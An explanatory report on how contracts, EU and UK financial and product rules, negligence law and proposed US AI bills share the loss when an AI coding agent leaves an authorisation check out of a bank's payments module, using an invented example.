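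The exclusions for combining output with other products differ in the same way. The release function has to work with the rest of the payments module and the bank's systems. Anthropic can exclude only the part of a claim that arises from the combination. Read literally, OpenAI's exclusion would remove the indemnity from almost any code a company uses.

An arbitrator might reject such a literal reading because it would leave programmers with a nearly worthless promise. But OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company deliberately chose different words for outputs than for the service itself. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI also promises to cover claims that the service infringes someone's rights, and it excludes those claims only "to the extent arising from" a modification or combination. If the agreement and the service terms conflict, the service terms prevail.

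A subcontractor still has good reason to fix a known fault, since a security hole in payment software is much more likely to cause a loss than a copyright claim is. But these terms are a reason to keep the agent's original version, which under Anthropic's wording would help show whether the disputed lines came from the agent or a person.

### What the vendor promises the bank

The bank's contract with the vendor should protect the bank much better than the model provider's terms protect the subcontractor. It would normally include a warranty that the module meets the specification. The bank's specification allowed only authorised staff to release held payments, so a module that doesn't check for authorisation breaches the warranty, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

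Vendors may still try to give weaker promises about work that AI produced. *Outsourcing Contracts and AI* (2026), an article on English-law contracts by Norton Rose Fulbright lawyers for the Society for Computers and Law, predicts that specific warranties for AI output will emerge. Whether a vendor promises accuracy could depend on whether a person makes the final decision or the AI acts alone. The article deals mainly with outsourced services that run on AI, so it applies to AI-written software partly by analogy.

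Acceptance can weaken the bank's position. In many contracts it triggers payment and starts a limited period in which the vendor must repair defects for free. The bank may not discover a missing authorisation check until after that period. It would then have to rely on another promise, such as a duty to use reasonable skill.

Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) discusses projects in which a contractor builds AI agents into a client's operations. The law firm recommends acceptance tests that measure how often such a system succeeds, because its results vary between attempts. The payments module is ordinary software and behaves the same way each time, so repeating the supervisor's test would add little. The bank instead needed a test in which a clerk tried to release a payment.

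Mayer Brown reports that integration contracts commonly exclude liability for indirect losses and cap liability for other losses based on the fees, with exceptions and higher "super caps" for certain risks. It warns that the fees may be small compared with the harm an autonomous system can cause, and that neither side can model the risk well. SCL expects some contracts to include a super cap for breaches caused by the supplier's use of AI. A bank would need to check how such a clause defined that use, since it might have to prove that an agent wrote the faulty code before the higher cap applied.

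The bank can also use the contract to find out about agents in advance. Mayer Brown suggests letting the contractor freely use any tool that the contract lists, that the client already uses or that meets the client's requirements. The contractor would need the client's approval for any other tool. This suggestion is about the tools inside an AI system, but a bank could apply the same rule to the coding agents that write its software. The rule would have to cover subcontractors too.

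Audit rights let a client inspect a supplier's records, staff and premises. SCL points out that visits and interviews reveal less when AI does the work, so contracts may need to specify which records the supplier keeps. Mayer Brown's list for agents that run in a client's business includes logs, prompts, model versions and test results, which the client should be able to see for some time after the contract ends. A bank could ask for similar records of coding sessions.

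### The argument over who bears the risk of AI

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, published in September 2026 by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises both clients and vendors, describes a typical dispute. A vendor uses AI coding tools to build a software module, and the AI introduces a security vulnerability. The client argues that the vendor's ordinary warranty should apply, just as it would to a human developer's mistake, because the vendor chose to use AI, picked the model and was in the best position to test the result.

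Vendors reply that AI output is probabilistic, so the same request can produce different results, and that the client's data and instructions partly shape the output. They also object to open-ended liability out of proportion to their fee, especially when the damage appears long after delivery.

The first objection seems weak for software. Once the agent has written the release function, the code doesn't change by itself, and the vendor can test it as often as it likes before delivery. The objection about fees is stronger, because a vendor that accepted the risk of a loss like the bank's on every project would have to raise its prices, buy more insurance or turn some work away.

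Morgan Lewis proposes a compromise in which each party bears the risks it controls. The vendor is responsible for producing work that meets the specification, using approved tools and testing properly. The client is responsible for the data and instructions it supplies, any changes it makes after delivery and any use outside the agreed purpose. If the parties agreed that the client would review the work before relying on it, the client also bears the risk of decisions it bases on that work. In the coding example, the vendor stays liable for a vulnerability in the code as delivered and tested, but the client bears the risk if it runs the code in an untested environment or modifies it without retesting.

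On these terms, the vendor would be liable to the bank because the bank's specification included the rule, the delivered code lacked the check, and the bank didn't change the code. But Morgan Lewis would leave ordinary defects under the general liability cap, with repair as the first remedy, and adding the missing check wouldn't recover the stolen money. Morgan Lewis allows higher caps for particular risks, such as breaches of confidentiality or data protection, and a bank would want unauthorised payments included.

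The proposal also excuses the vendor if the client fails to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as a human review. If the contract required the bank's engineers to read all code that moves money and they skipped the release function, the vendor could argue that the bank was responsible for the loss. A client with few engineers should be careful about accepting a duty to inspect the code, because a right to inspect it doesn't carry the same risk.

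Control can also be hard to establish. Mayer Brown starts from the same principle but warns that many failures have causes that no one party fully controls. In the invented example, the vendor, the subcontractor and the bank all made mistakes. A contract can make the vendor answer for its subcontractor's mistakes as if they were its own, but the vendor would still argue that the bank's incomplete tests and the stolen password contributed to the loss.

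Outsourcing contracts often have a procedure for that argument. SCL describes "relief events", which excuse the vendor for a breach the client caused. A late or ambiguous specification could count as one. The stolen password probably would not, because the check was already missing when the vendor delivered the module. The vendor could still use the theft to argue for a lower payment.

SCL also notes that suppliers often have to find and correct the root cause of a breach, which can be impossible with an opaque AI system. Faulty code is easier to correct, because an engineer can find and repair the missing check without knowing why the agent omitted it. But repairing one function would not prevent the same omission elsewhere, so the vendor would still have to discover that its work order had left out the rule.

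### Why the bank's terms may not reach the model provider

A flow-down clause requires a supplier to impose the client's terms on its own suppliers. Such clauses often give the client a right to audit the subcontractor, or to take over the subcontract in certain circumstances. The bank could use one to make the subcontractor disclose its use of agents, keep the session logs and have a second engineer read each change.

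The clause is unlikely to work with a model provider. SCL explains that suppliers may have little bargaining power over large AI companies and may pass the AI company's terms on to the client. It suggests that contracts may come to have one set of rules for AI infrastructure, where the client would have little say, and another for other subcontracting. Regulated industries such as finance already use a two-tier approach.

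If the vendor passed on the model provider's terms, the bank could end up accepting AI-written code "as is" despite paying the vendor $4 million to get it right. Even a short clause saying "third-party AI terms apply" to the deliverables could let the vendor argue that the bank had agreed to this. The bank can avoid the problem by making the vendor's warranties apply regardless of which tools anyone used.

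AI companies impose such terms on their own suppliers. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) requires subcontractors to apply its safeguards to all the systems, staff and processes that handle confidential data. So flow-down is workable in this industry, but a customer that spends $60,000 a year can't make OpenAI accept such terms.

The bank could get a direct contract with the model provider by opening the account itself. Mayer Brown assumes this arrangement in its guide, with the contractor authorised to use the client's AI tools. The firm reports that many companies like it, largely because inputs and outputs stay within their own environment. The bank would gain the provider's indemnity for intellectual property claims and could see the prompts and outputs, which Anthropic must otherwise treat as the subcontractor's confidential information.

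But the bank would then be the "customer" responsible for evaluating the outputs. The vendor might argue that checking the agent's code had become the bank's job, unless its contract with the bank ruled this out. The bank would also recover little if something went wrong, because the provider's liability would still be capped at a year of model fees.

### How common these clauses are

The best available figures come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, which compares a sample of AI companies' contracts with contracts for software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent and use online. The data are from around early 2025 and come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts.

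| Clause | AI contracts | SaaS contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the seller's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the seller to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Liability caps are therefore normal for all kinds of software, but AI companies promise less about how their products will perform. Only 33% of the AI contracts offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, so Anthropic and OpenAI are more generous than most of the sample on this point. Mack doesn't give the sample size, and standard terms may have changed since.

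These contracts resemble the subcontractor's agreement with the model provider. They don't show what vendors promise their outsourcing clients. There appears to be no comparable count of those promises, only lawyers' impressions. In April 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reported that sophisticated buyers were pushing for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to outcomes. Vendors were resisting some of these demands, but the balance was slowly shifting in deals where AI did critical work. In September, the firm still thought the market had not settled on a single approach.

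Clients that hire large law firms probably get better terms than most. Small subcontracts are less likely to include detailed AI clauses, and even when they do, the engineers doing the work may never see them.

### Who pays the $9 million

Suppose every contract in the invented example caps liability at 100% of its fees, or at one year of fees for the model provider. Suppose the whole loss is recoverable and each company is liable to the one above it. The bank recovers $4 million from the vendor, which is the vendor's full fee, and bears the remaining $5 million. The vendor recovers $600,000 from the subcontractor and bears $3.4 million. If the subcontractor recovers the full $60,000 from the model provider, it bears $540,000.

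The vendor and the subcontractor would each lose exactly what they had kept of their fee after paying their own supplier. The vendor, for example, received $4 million and passed on $600,000, so it would lose the remaining $3.4 million and still have to pay its staff. The bank would nevertheless bear more than half of the total loss.

The model provider would probably owe nothing. The liability cap only sets the most it could owe. To recover anything, the subcontractor would have to show that the provider broke a promise, and the provider made none about the quality of the code. The subcontractor had also agreed to evaluate the code itself. Even if it could show a breach, the provider would argue that compensation owed to a vendor over a theft at a bank is an indirect loss. Under Anthropic's terms, a customer outside Europe would also have to take the dispute to arbitration in San Francisco,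 where legal costs could easily exceed $60,000.

The subcontractor might owe nothing either, because it could argue that it delivered what the vendor's work order specified. The vendor would have to rely on a more general promise, such as a duty to follow good security practice. If that failed, the vendor would bear the full $4 million.

The result also depends on the caps and on which losses count. The table first shows the split at 100% caps, then the split if the model provider pays nothing.

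| Terms and outcome | Bank | Vendor | Subcontractor | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All caps at 100% of fees, every claim succeeds | $5 million | $3.4 million | $540,000 | $60,000 |
| Same caps, provider owes nothing | $5 million | $3.4 million | $600,000 | $0 |
| Same caps, subcontractor owes nothing either | $5 million | $4 million | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor's cap at 200%, subcontractor's at 100% | $1 million | $7.4 million | $600,000 | $0 |
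| Both caps at 200% | $1 million | $6.8 million | $1.2 million | $0 |
| Caps at 100%, only $3 million of the loss is direct | $6 million | $2.4 million | $600,000 | $0 |
| Caps at 100%, the whole loss is indirect | $9 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Raising the vendor's cap helps the bank a great deal, but the vendor bears almost all of the extra cost. Even if the subcontractor's cap also doubles, the vendor recovers only another $600,000. A small subcontractor may not have that much money, so the vendor would want to know whether it has insurance that covers AI-written code.

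An exclusion of indirect losses could matter more than any cap. The bank would argue that the theft resulted directly from software that lets any clerk release payments, while the vendor would argue that the loss is indirect because a criminal had to steal a password and misuse the function. The outcome would depend on the contract's wording and its governing law, under which some exclusions may be unenforceable. The bank could avoid most of this argument by having the contract list stolen funds and the cost of reimbursing customers among the losses the vendor must cover.

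## Which duties does the law impose whatever the contracts say?

Contracts determine how the companies that sign them share a loss, but they can't release a bank from its duties to its supervisors or a manufacturer from its liability to people its product injures. Legislators, regulators and courts set those duties, most of which protect someone other than the bank. The table shows where the main rules stood on 5 December 2026.

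| Rule | Status | Who carries the main duty | Could the bank use it to recover the $9 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Applies since January 2025; subcontracting rules since July 2025 | Bank | No |
| UK outsourcing rules and senior managers regime | In force | Bank and its senior managers | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since September 2026; most others from December 2027 | Manufacturer | No direct claim |
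| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturer | No |
| Negligence in English and US law | In force | Vendor and subcontractor | Perhaps from the vendor, rarely from the subcontractor |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; many high-risk duties from December 2027 | Model provider, for those models | No |
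| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Model provider | Probably not, even if Congress passed it |

### The bank that runs the software

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how banks use technology suppliers. A bank stays fully responsible for complying with financial law however much work it outsources. DORA covers digital services provided on an ongoing basis, and the official categories banks use to report these services include software development. A single purchase of finished software might fall outside DORA, but the act would apply if the vendor also maintained the software. The strictest rules apply to services that support a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Releasing payments would almost certainly qualify.

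*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) sets out what a bank must know about subcontractors that support such a function. The rules took effect on 22 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). Before signing, the bank must decide whether the vendor may subcontract the work. It must also make sure that the vendor can identify every relevant subcontractor, assess their abilities and monitor the risks they create. The contract must make the vendor responsible for the subcontractors' services and require it to write security standards into the subcontract. Each subcontractor must give the bank and its supervisors the same rights of access, inspection and audit as the vendor does.

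The vendor must also tell the bank in good time about material changes to its subcontracting. It can make them only if the bank approves or doesn't object within the notice period. The bank may use the vendor's own assessment of a subcontractor, but this doesn't limit the bank's final responsibility.

A bank in the EU that followed these rules would have known the subcontractor's name and could have inspected its records. It might still not have known about the coding agent, which the rules don't mention. If the subcontractor adopted the agent halfway through the project, the vendor would have to tell the bank only if this counted as a material change to the subcontracting arrangements. The regulation doesn't define "material change", so a bank that wants to be told about such agents should define the term in its contract.

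Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2025/532* explains that the Commission rejected an earlier draft of the rules in January 2025 because an article on monitoring the subcontracting chain went beyond what DORA authorised. Under the final rules, the bank should still have enough expertise to monitor the risks of subcontracted services, but the vendor does much of the routine monitoring.

It is less clear whether the model provider counts as a subcontractor. The Commission tells banks to concentrate on subcontractors that "effectively underpin" the service, including any whose disruption would impair its security or continuity. The provider looks more like the supplier of a tool, because the subcontractor used the model only to write the release function, and the bank could go on releasing payments if the provider shut down. The provider would fit the Commission's description if the function consulted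 a model every time it ran. The case for including it is also stronger if the subcontractor maintains the module and could not repair it quickly without the agent.

This test suits outages better than faulty code. A supplier can introduce a serious flaw into a bank's most important function even if the function would keep running without that supplier. The bank could therefore comply with the subcontracting rules without considering the model that wrote the code.

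A separate set of DORA rules, from 2024, requires banks to analyse and test suppliers' software, including the source code where feasible, before using it in live systems. A bank therefore can't rely on the vendor's word instead of doing its own checks. But the rules allow automated tools and don't require a person to compare each function with the specification, so a bank could follow them and still fail to notice that the authorisation check is missing.

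DORA also lets EU supervisors oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included Capgemini and TCS, two of the vendors that use OpenAI's Codex, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority similarly requires a firm that outsources to make sure its supplier cooperates with the regulator, gives access to data and premises, and discloses developments that could affect its work (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). Technology suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms, which brought the suppliers indirectly within the regulatory system. A model provider that sells a $60,000 subscription to a software subcontractor has no such reason to offer special terms.

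The Prudential Regulation Authority classes the design and build of a platform that the bank runs itself as a third-party arrangement other than outsourcing. But it expects controls as strong as those for outsourcing where the risk is as great, so the classification should make little difference for a payments module.

Under the senior managers regime, which led to the fine on TSB's chief information officer, a regulator must show that the person in charge of an area failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. Reed and colleagues note that the Financial Conduct Authority suggested in earlier publications that it was unlikely to excuse a firm on the grounds that an AI had acted autonomously. The Mills Review, the Authority's 2026 review of AI in retail finance, left the question to future reform. The bank would be in a worse position than a firm whose AI made an unexpected decision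 in live use, because the release function sat unchanged in the module until someone at the bank approved it.

In practice, the duty is less absolute than it sounds. Reed and colleagues point out that good governance can reduce risk but can't remove it, and that regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. A manager who asked who had tested the release function with an unauthorised account, and kept a record of the answer, would be in a much stronger position than one who accepted "code review complete".

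Britain can also regulate suppliers directly. Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or public confidence in it. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected the Treasury to designate major AI providers by the end of the year. A designated provider would have to assess itself annually, rehearse failures and manage incidents. These duties concern its resilience and would not make it answer for bad code written by a subcontractor's AI agent.

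Customers can hold the bank responsible too. EU and British payment law obliges a bank to refund most unauthorised payments quickly, so customers whose money the thieves took could claim it back without knowing that a subcontractor existed. In the United States, people harmed by weak security often sue the company they trusted with their information. Bloomberg Law's *‘Vibecoding’ Privacy Risks Require Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2026) reported in May that no federal court had yet dealt with a data breach through software that AI had written from people's instructions. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that a company would have to show it took reasonable precautions, and one plaintiffs' lawyer thought it would hardly matter whether a person or an AI agent had made the mistake.

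### The maker of a product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for commercially supplied hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must protect their products against unauthorised access, and the release function plainly fails this requirement. They must also use due diligence when they build in components from other companies or open-source projects, so that these don't compromise the product's security. The Act doesn't prescribe one method. A manufacturer might test the component, study its security history or examine the code.

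The Act covers some software made for a single business customer, but relaxes a few requirements for it. The vendor would probably be the manufacturer if it supplied the module under its own name, and the subcontractor's function would be a component of that module. If the vendor only lent engineers to a bank that directed their work, it could argue that it sold a service, not a product. The bank isn't a manufacturer if it only uses software internally, but it becomes one if it has an app developed and offers it to customers under its own brand.

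The coding agent isn't a component, because no part of it ships with the module. The vendor therefore owes due diligence on the code it received, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The vendor still has this duty if it didn't know an agent was used.

Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. They won't apply to a module that the vendor supplied earlier unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. The reporting duties already apply, including to older products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. If the Act covers the payments module, the vendor would have to report the missing check soon after it learned how the thieves had released the payments. Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5%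 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the bank wouldn't receive that money.

The revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation only to individuals. It expressly treats software as a product, which settles a long dispute under the 1985 directive it replaces. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. A contract can't exclude or limit this liability.

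The bank still can't use the directive to recover its $9 million. Only natural persons can claim, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Businesses can negotiate warranties, buy insurance and test what they buy, whereas an injured person usually had no chance to do any of these. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes. Purely financial loss doesn't count as damage, so a customer whose savings disappeared would have to rely on payment law.

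The result would differ if the same mistake injured someone. Suppose a subcontractor's agent left an authorisation check out of the software for an insulin pump, and an intruder changed a patient's dose. The patient could claim the full amount from the pump's manufacturer, which couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the intruder. The subcontractor could also be liable as the maker of a defective component. If the subcontractor was a small company and the manufacturer had agreed in their contract not to recover the loss from it, the directive would enforce that agreement.

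The provider of the coding model would probably not be liable as a component maker, since its model isn't in the pump. A lawyer might argue that the agent was itself a defective product that caused the injury, but would have to overcome the fact that several people could have reviewed and tested the code before the injury. No court has ruled on this under the new directive because it doesn't apply yet.

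### The vendor and the subcontractor

Under English law, a business's contract to supply a service normally includes an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill, so the vendor can owe this duty even if its contract doesn't mention it. A court would judge the vendor by what a competent software developer would have done. Missing permission checks are a well-known problem, and the security non-profit OWASP puts access control failures first in its list of the most serious web application risks.

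Someone without a contract would have to sue for negligence, a civil wrong that requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it and a resulting loss. Such a claim depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Reed and colleagues cite Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works, and they note that the law doesn't make people absolutely liable for machines that fail. That argument may protect a company whose agent does something bizarre in live use. It gives much less protection to a vendor that had weeks to examine a finished function, because the vendor can know that the code needs testing without foreseeing exactly how the agent will fail.

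It may also be hard to say what standard an AI has to meet. Reed and colleagues suggest asking whether it performed at least as well as a person would have in the same situation. A court could apply that test to delivered code without an explanation of the model's behaviour, by asking whether a competent team would have handed over a payment function that any logged-in employee could use.

The main obstacle for the bank is the economic-loss rule. Courts usually refuse compensation in negligence for financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property. Otherwise a single careless act could bring claims from a huge number of people, and businesses could sue in negligence to escape what they had agreed about risk. The bank's $9 million loss is purely financial, because the faulty function injured nobody and damaged no property.

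English law makes an exception when one party takes on responsibility to another for a task. The House of Lords recognised this for careless statements in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) and extended it to professional services in *Henderson v Merrett* (1994). The bank might therefore be able to sue the vendor in negligence as well as for breach of contract. The negligence claim can help with time limits, but a well-drafted liability cap will cover both claims.

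A vendor's software subcontractor is in a different position because a bank probably could not sue it directly for financial loss. In the construction case *Simaan v Pilkington* (1988), the Court of Appeal refused to let a main contractor bypass an intermediate company and sue the supplier of faulty glass for the contractor's financial loss, because the parties had arranged their rights through a chain of contracts. Construction cases apply to software only by analogy.

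Direct contact between the subcontractor and the bank could change that. If the subcontractor had told the bank in a signed statement that a second engineer had checked who could release payments, and the bank had relied on it, the bank could argue that the subcontractor had accepted responsibility for the statement. Under a 1999 Act, the vendor and the subcontractor can also agree that the bank may enforce parts of their contract, though many commercial contracts exclude this.

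English law also limits exclusion clauses. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Many other exclusions, including those in a supplier's standard terms, must be reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a software error led a council to overestimate how many people would pay a local tax. The courts refused to enforce the supplier's £100,000 cap on liability, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause capping liability at the contract price between two experienced businesses of similar bargaining strength.

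The bank's position looks closer to Watford's than to St Albans', so it should expect a cap of $4 million to stand. Even the Act's limited protection can disappear in offshore outsourcing, because its main controls on exclusion clauses don't apply when English law governs a contract only by the parties' choice and another country's law would otherwise apply.

American law varies by state but often reaches the same result. The Indianapolis public library hired an architect, which subcontracted work to engineering firms, and the library later spent heavily on repairing a defective garage. In 2010 the Indiana Supreme Court held that the library couldn't sue the engineering firms in negligence for this loss, because a network of contracts connected all of them. American courts have also generally refused to recognise "computer malpractice", which would hold programmers to a stricter professional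 duty like the one for doctors and lawyers, but claims for ordinary negligence and breach of contract remain available.

A company that is seriously careless can lose the protection of some of these limits. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines put its loss at more than $500 million. A Georgia judge ruled in May 2025 that Delta could pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, even though the companies had a contract. Delta alleged that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the fault, but the judge didn't decide whether that was true or whether CrowdStrike had to pay. New York courts won't enforce a liability cap against gross negligence, which they define as something close to reckless indifference.

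A reviewer who read the release function and did not notice that the check was missing was probably not grossly negligent. A vendor would be more likely to be found grossly negligent if it told the bank it reviewed every change but let an agent approve its own code for moving money. To argue gross negligence, a client needs to know what happened during the review.

### Selling software to the US government

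From 2022, US federal agencies had to collect a signed statement, called an attestation, that the producer of their software followed specified secure-development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew this government-wide requirement as too burdensome and let each agency choose its own approach according to risk. Agencies can still require the old form.

An April 2025 memo from the federal budget office covers how agencies should write contracts for AI systems and services, including terms on data, testing and dependence on one supplier. It excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work. If the invented vendor sold its payments module to a federal agency, its subcontractor's coding agent would probably fall under this exception unless the agency had asked for AI to be used. The agency would have to add its own clause to learn about the agent.

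A vendor that does sign a statement risks liability under the False Claims Act if the statement is false. A company that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with insecure software while misrepresenting their security. A vendor that certifies every supplier's code without asking how anyone reviewed it could face a similar claim.

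### The model provider

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models, but the bank's payments module is ordinary software that an AI helped to write. The Act's duties therefore concern the AI tool at the start of the chain and mostly don't cover the code it produces.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested their models, and inform companies that build AI systems on them about the models' capabilities and limits. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The maker of a coding agent built on another company's model would receive the information about capabilities and limits, but the subcontractor has no equivalent right because it only uses the finished agent. Reed and colleagues add that this information is generic, because a model's developer can't predict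 the risks of each use.

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EU adopted it on 8 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The amendment postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review). Systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

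The Act's most direct supply-chain duty is among those postponed. It will require the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of the tools and components used in it, covering the information and technical access the maker needs. The duty doesn't apply to the bank's release function, but it could matter if the bank bought an AI system to assess borrowers. Even then, it isn't clear whether a coding agent that wrote some of the system's code would count as a tool "used" in it.

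The Act doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against model providers therefore depend on each country's own law and on the Product Liability Directive, which excludes the bank's loss.

US law has not settled whether the company that develops an AI or the company that uses it should pay when the AI causes harm. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reported that senior figures around the Trump administration preferred existing liability law to new safety rules. But legal experts told Eastland that few precedents show who is responsible or how careful a developer has to be. Fault is also harder to establish because both the developer and the user influence what a model does.

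The SAFE AI Act, one of several proposals in Congress, would create federal safety requirements for the most advanced AI models. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a discussion draft on 2 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an "ambitious liability regime" in the draft that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

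The draft would not easily fill the gap left by the contracts, even though the bank is a third party to the subcontractor's agreement with the model provider. The agent took no action against the bank. It wrote incomplete code for its own user, companies passed the code on, and thieves exploited it months later. A court would have to stretch "action" a long way to include leaving out a line of code. The proposal is much better suited to an agent that breaks into another company's systems, though the sponsors could still change the wording.

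Other proposals have similar limits. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A bill text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would apply product liability to AI systems. It would treat the subcontractor as a "deployer" of the coding agent, but it wouldn't cover the payments module, because the module isn't an AI system.

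### Should liability follow contribution, knowledge and control?

Reed and colleagues argue that the law now puts too much of the risk on the company that uses an AI. Only developers know their models' weaknesses, only users know what they will use the models for, and confidentiality discourages everyone from sharing what they know. The user can therefore be liable for a risk it could neither understand nor control. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. Microsoft, which sells coding agents, helped to fund this research, although a proposal to regulate AI suppliers more closely doesn't obviously favour the company.

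In the bank's case, the vendor knew the rule about authorised staff and left it out of the work order. The subcontractor controlled the review. The bank knew its own staff roles and could have tested the function as a clerk. The model provider knew that its model makes mistakes, but not that this code was for a bank. On these criteria, most of the liability would fall on the vendor, the subcontractor and the bank, and very little on the provider.

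A rule based on what a company knew can reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues warn that close monitoring produces evidence against the company that does it, while minimal monitoring lets a company plead that it didn't know. A vendor that never asked whether its subcontractor used agents might owe less than one that asked and kept records. Courts can reduce this problem by asking what a company should have known, but someone still has to prove that.

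The reasons for holding one party responsible are mostly practical. A supervisor can find the bank, demand its records and fine it, while a subcontractor may be abroad, short of money or out of business. The British regulators couldn't fine TSB's supplier. Customers would have to wait much longer for compensation if every claim required an inquiry into who wrote which prompt. A bank that knows it will be held responsible also has a reason to choose its vendor carefully and insist on checks. Its influence weakens further down the chain, since it can dictate terms to a vendor but not to a model provider.

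These positions are similar in that Reed and colleagues would also keep the regulated firm primarily responsible, because it governs the setting in which the AI works. They would add duties for its suppliers without letting the firm shift blame to them. The harder disagreement is over who bears the loss when one of the companies at fault can't pay.

Suppose a court could ignore the contracts and assigned 30% of the fault to the bank, 40% to the vendor, 25% to the subcontractor and 5% to the model provider. These shares are invented. The bank would bear $2.7 million, while the vendor would owe $3.6 million, the subcontractor $2.25 million and the model provider $450,000. If each company owed only its own share and the subcontractor could pay only $600,000, the bank would also bear the missing $1.65 million, for a total of $4.35 million.

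Under joint and several liability, the bank could instead collect the full $6.3 million owed by the other three from any one of them. It would choose the vendor, which could then recover $600,000 from the subcontractor and $450,000 from the provider. The vendor would bear $5.25 million. The total is the same, but the vendor, which chose the subcontractor, now bears the risk that the subcontractor is insolvent. That seems fairer to the bank, though it gives small vendors a reason to avoid subcontractors without good insurance.

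English law lets a company that pays compensation recover a fair share from others liable for the same damage. But if the subcontractor owed the bank no duty of care, the vendor can't claim a contribution on that basis and has to rely on the subcontract, subject to its liability cap.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, combines the two approaches in a model bill for US states. Developers, distributors and users of a frontier model could be jointly and severally liable, and each would ultimately bear a share based on its actual contribution to the harm. The bill would also void business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto others. A second model bill from the institute would impose strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, and would void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. A model provider could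 then no longer use its terms to pass a claim back to a subcontractor. But the product-liability bill builds on existing state law, so the bank would probably face the economic-loss rule again.

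## What records can show who checked the code?

A court can divide liability by what each company knew and controlled only if someone kept evidence of it. Software teams already use several kinds of record that can travel with code from one company to the next. Together, these records document the code's provenance, meaning where it came from, what produced it and what happened to it. Engineers designed most of them to catch tampering, so they show who approved the release function more reliably than whether that person thought about authorisation.

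### Commit history and signatures

Most teams keep their code in Git, a program that stores every saved version. Each commit records the state of the files, the author's name, the time, a short message and the identifier of the commit before it. Git computes the commit's identifier from all of this with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string that changes if even one character does. Altering an old commit therefore changes its identifier and those of all later commits. If the bank notes the latest identifier at delivery, it can later tell whether anyone has rewritten the history up to that point.

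An engineer can type any name as the author of a commit. A digital signature is stronger evidence. The engineer makes it with a private key that nobody else should have, and the bank checks it with the matching public key. Git can check the signature with a single command, but the bank needs the commits themselves and a reliable list of which key belongs to which engineer.

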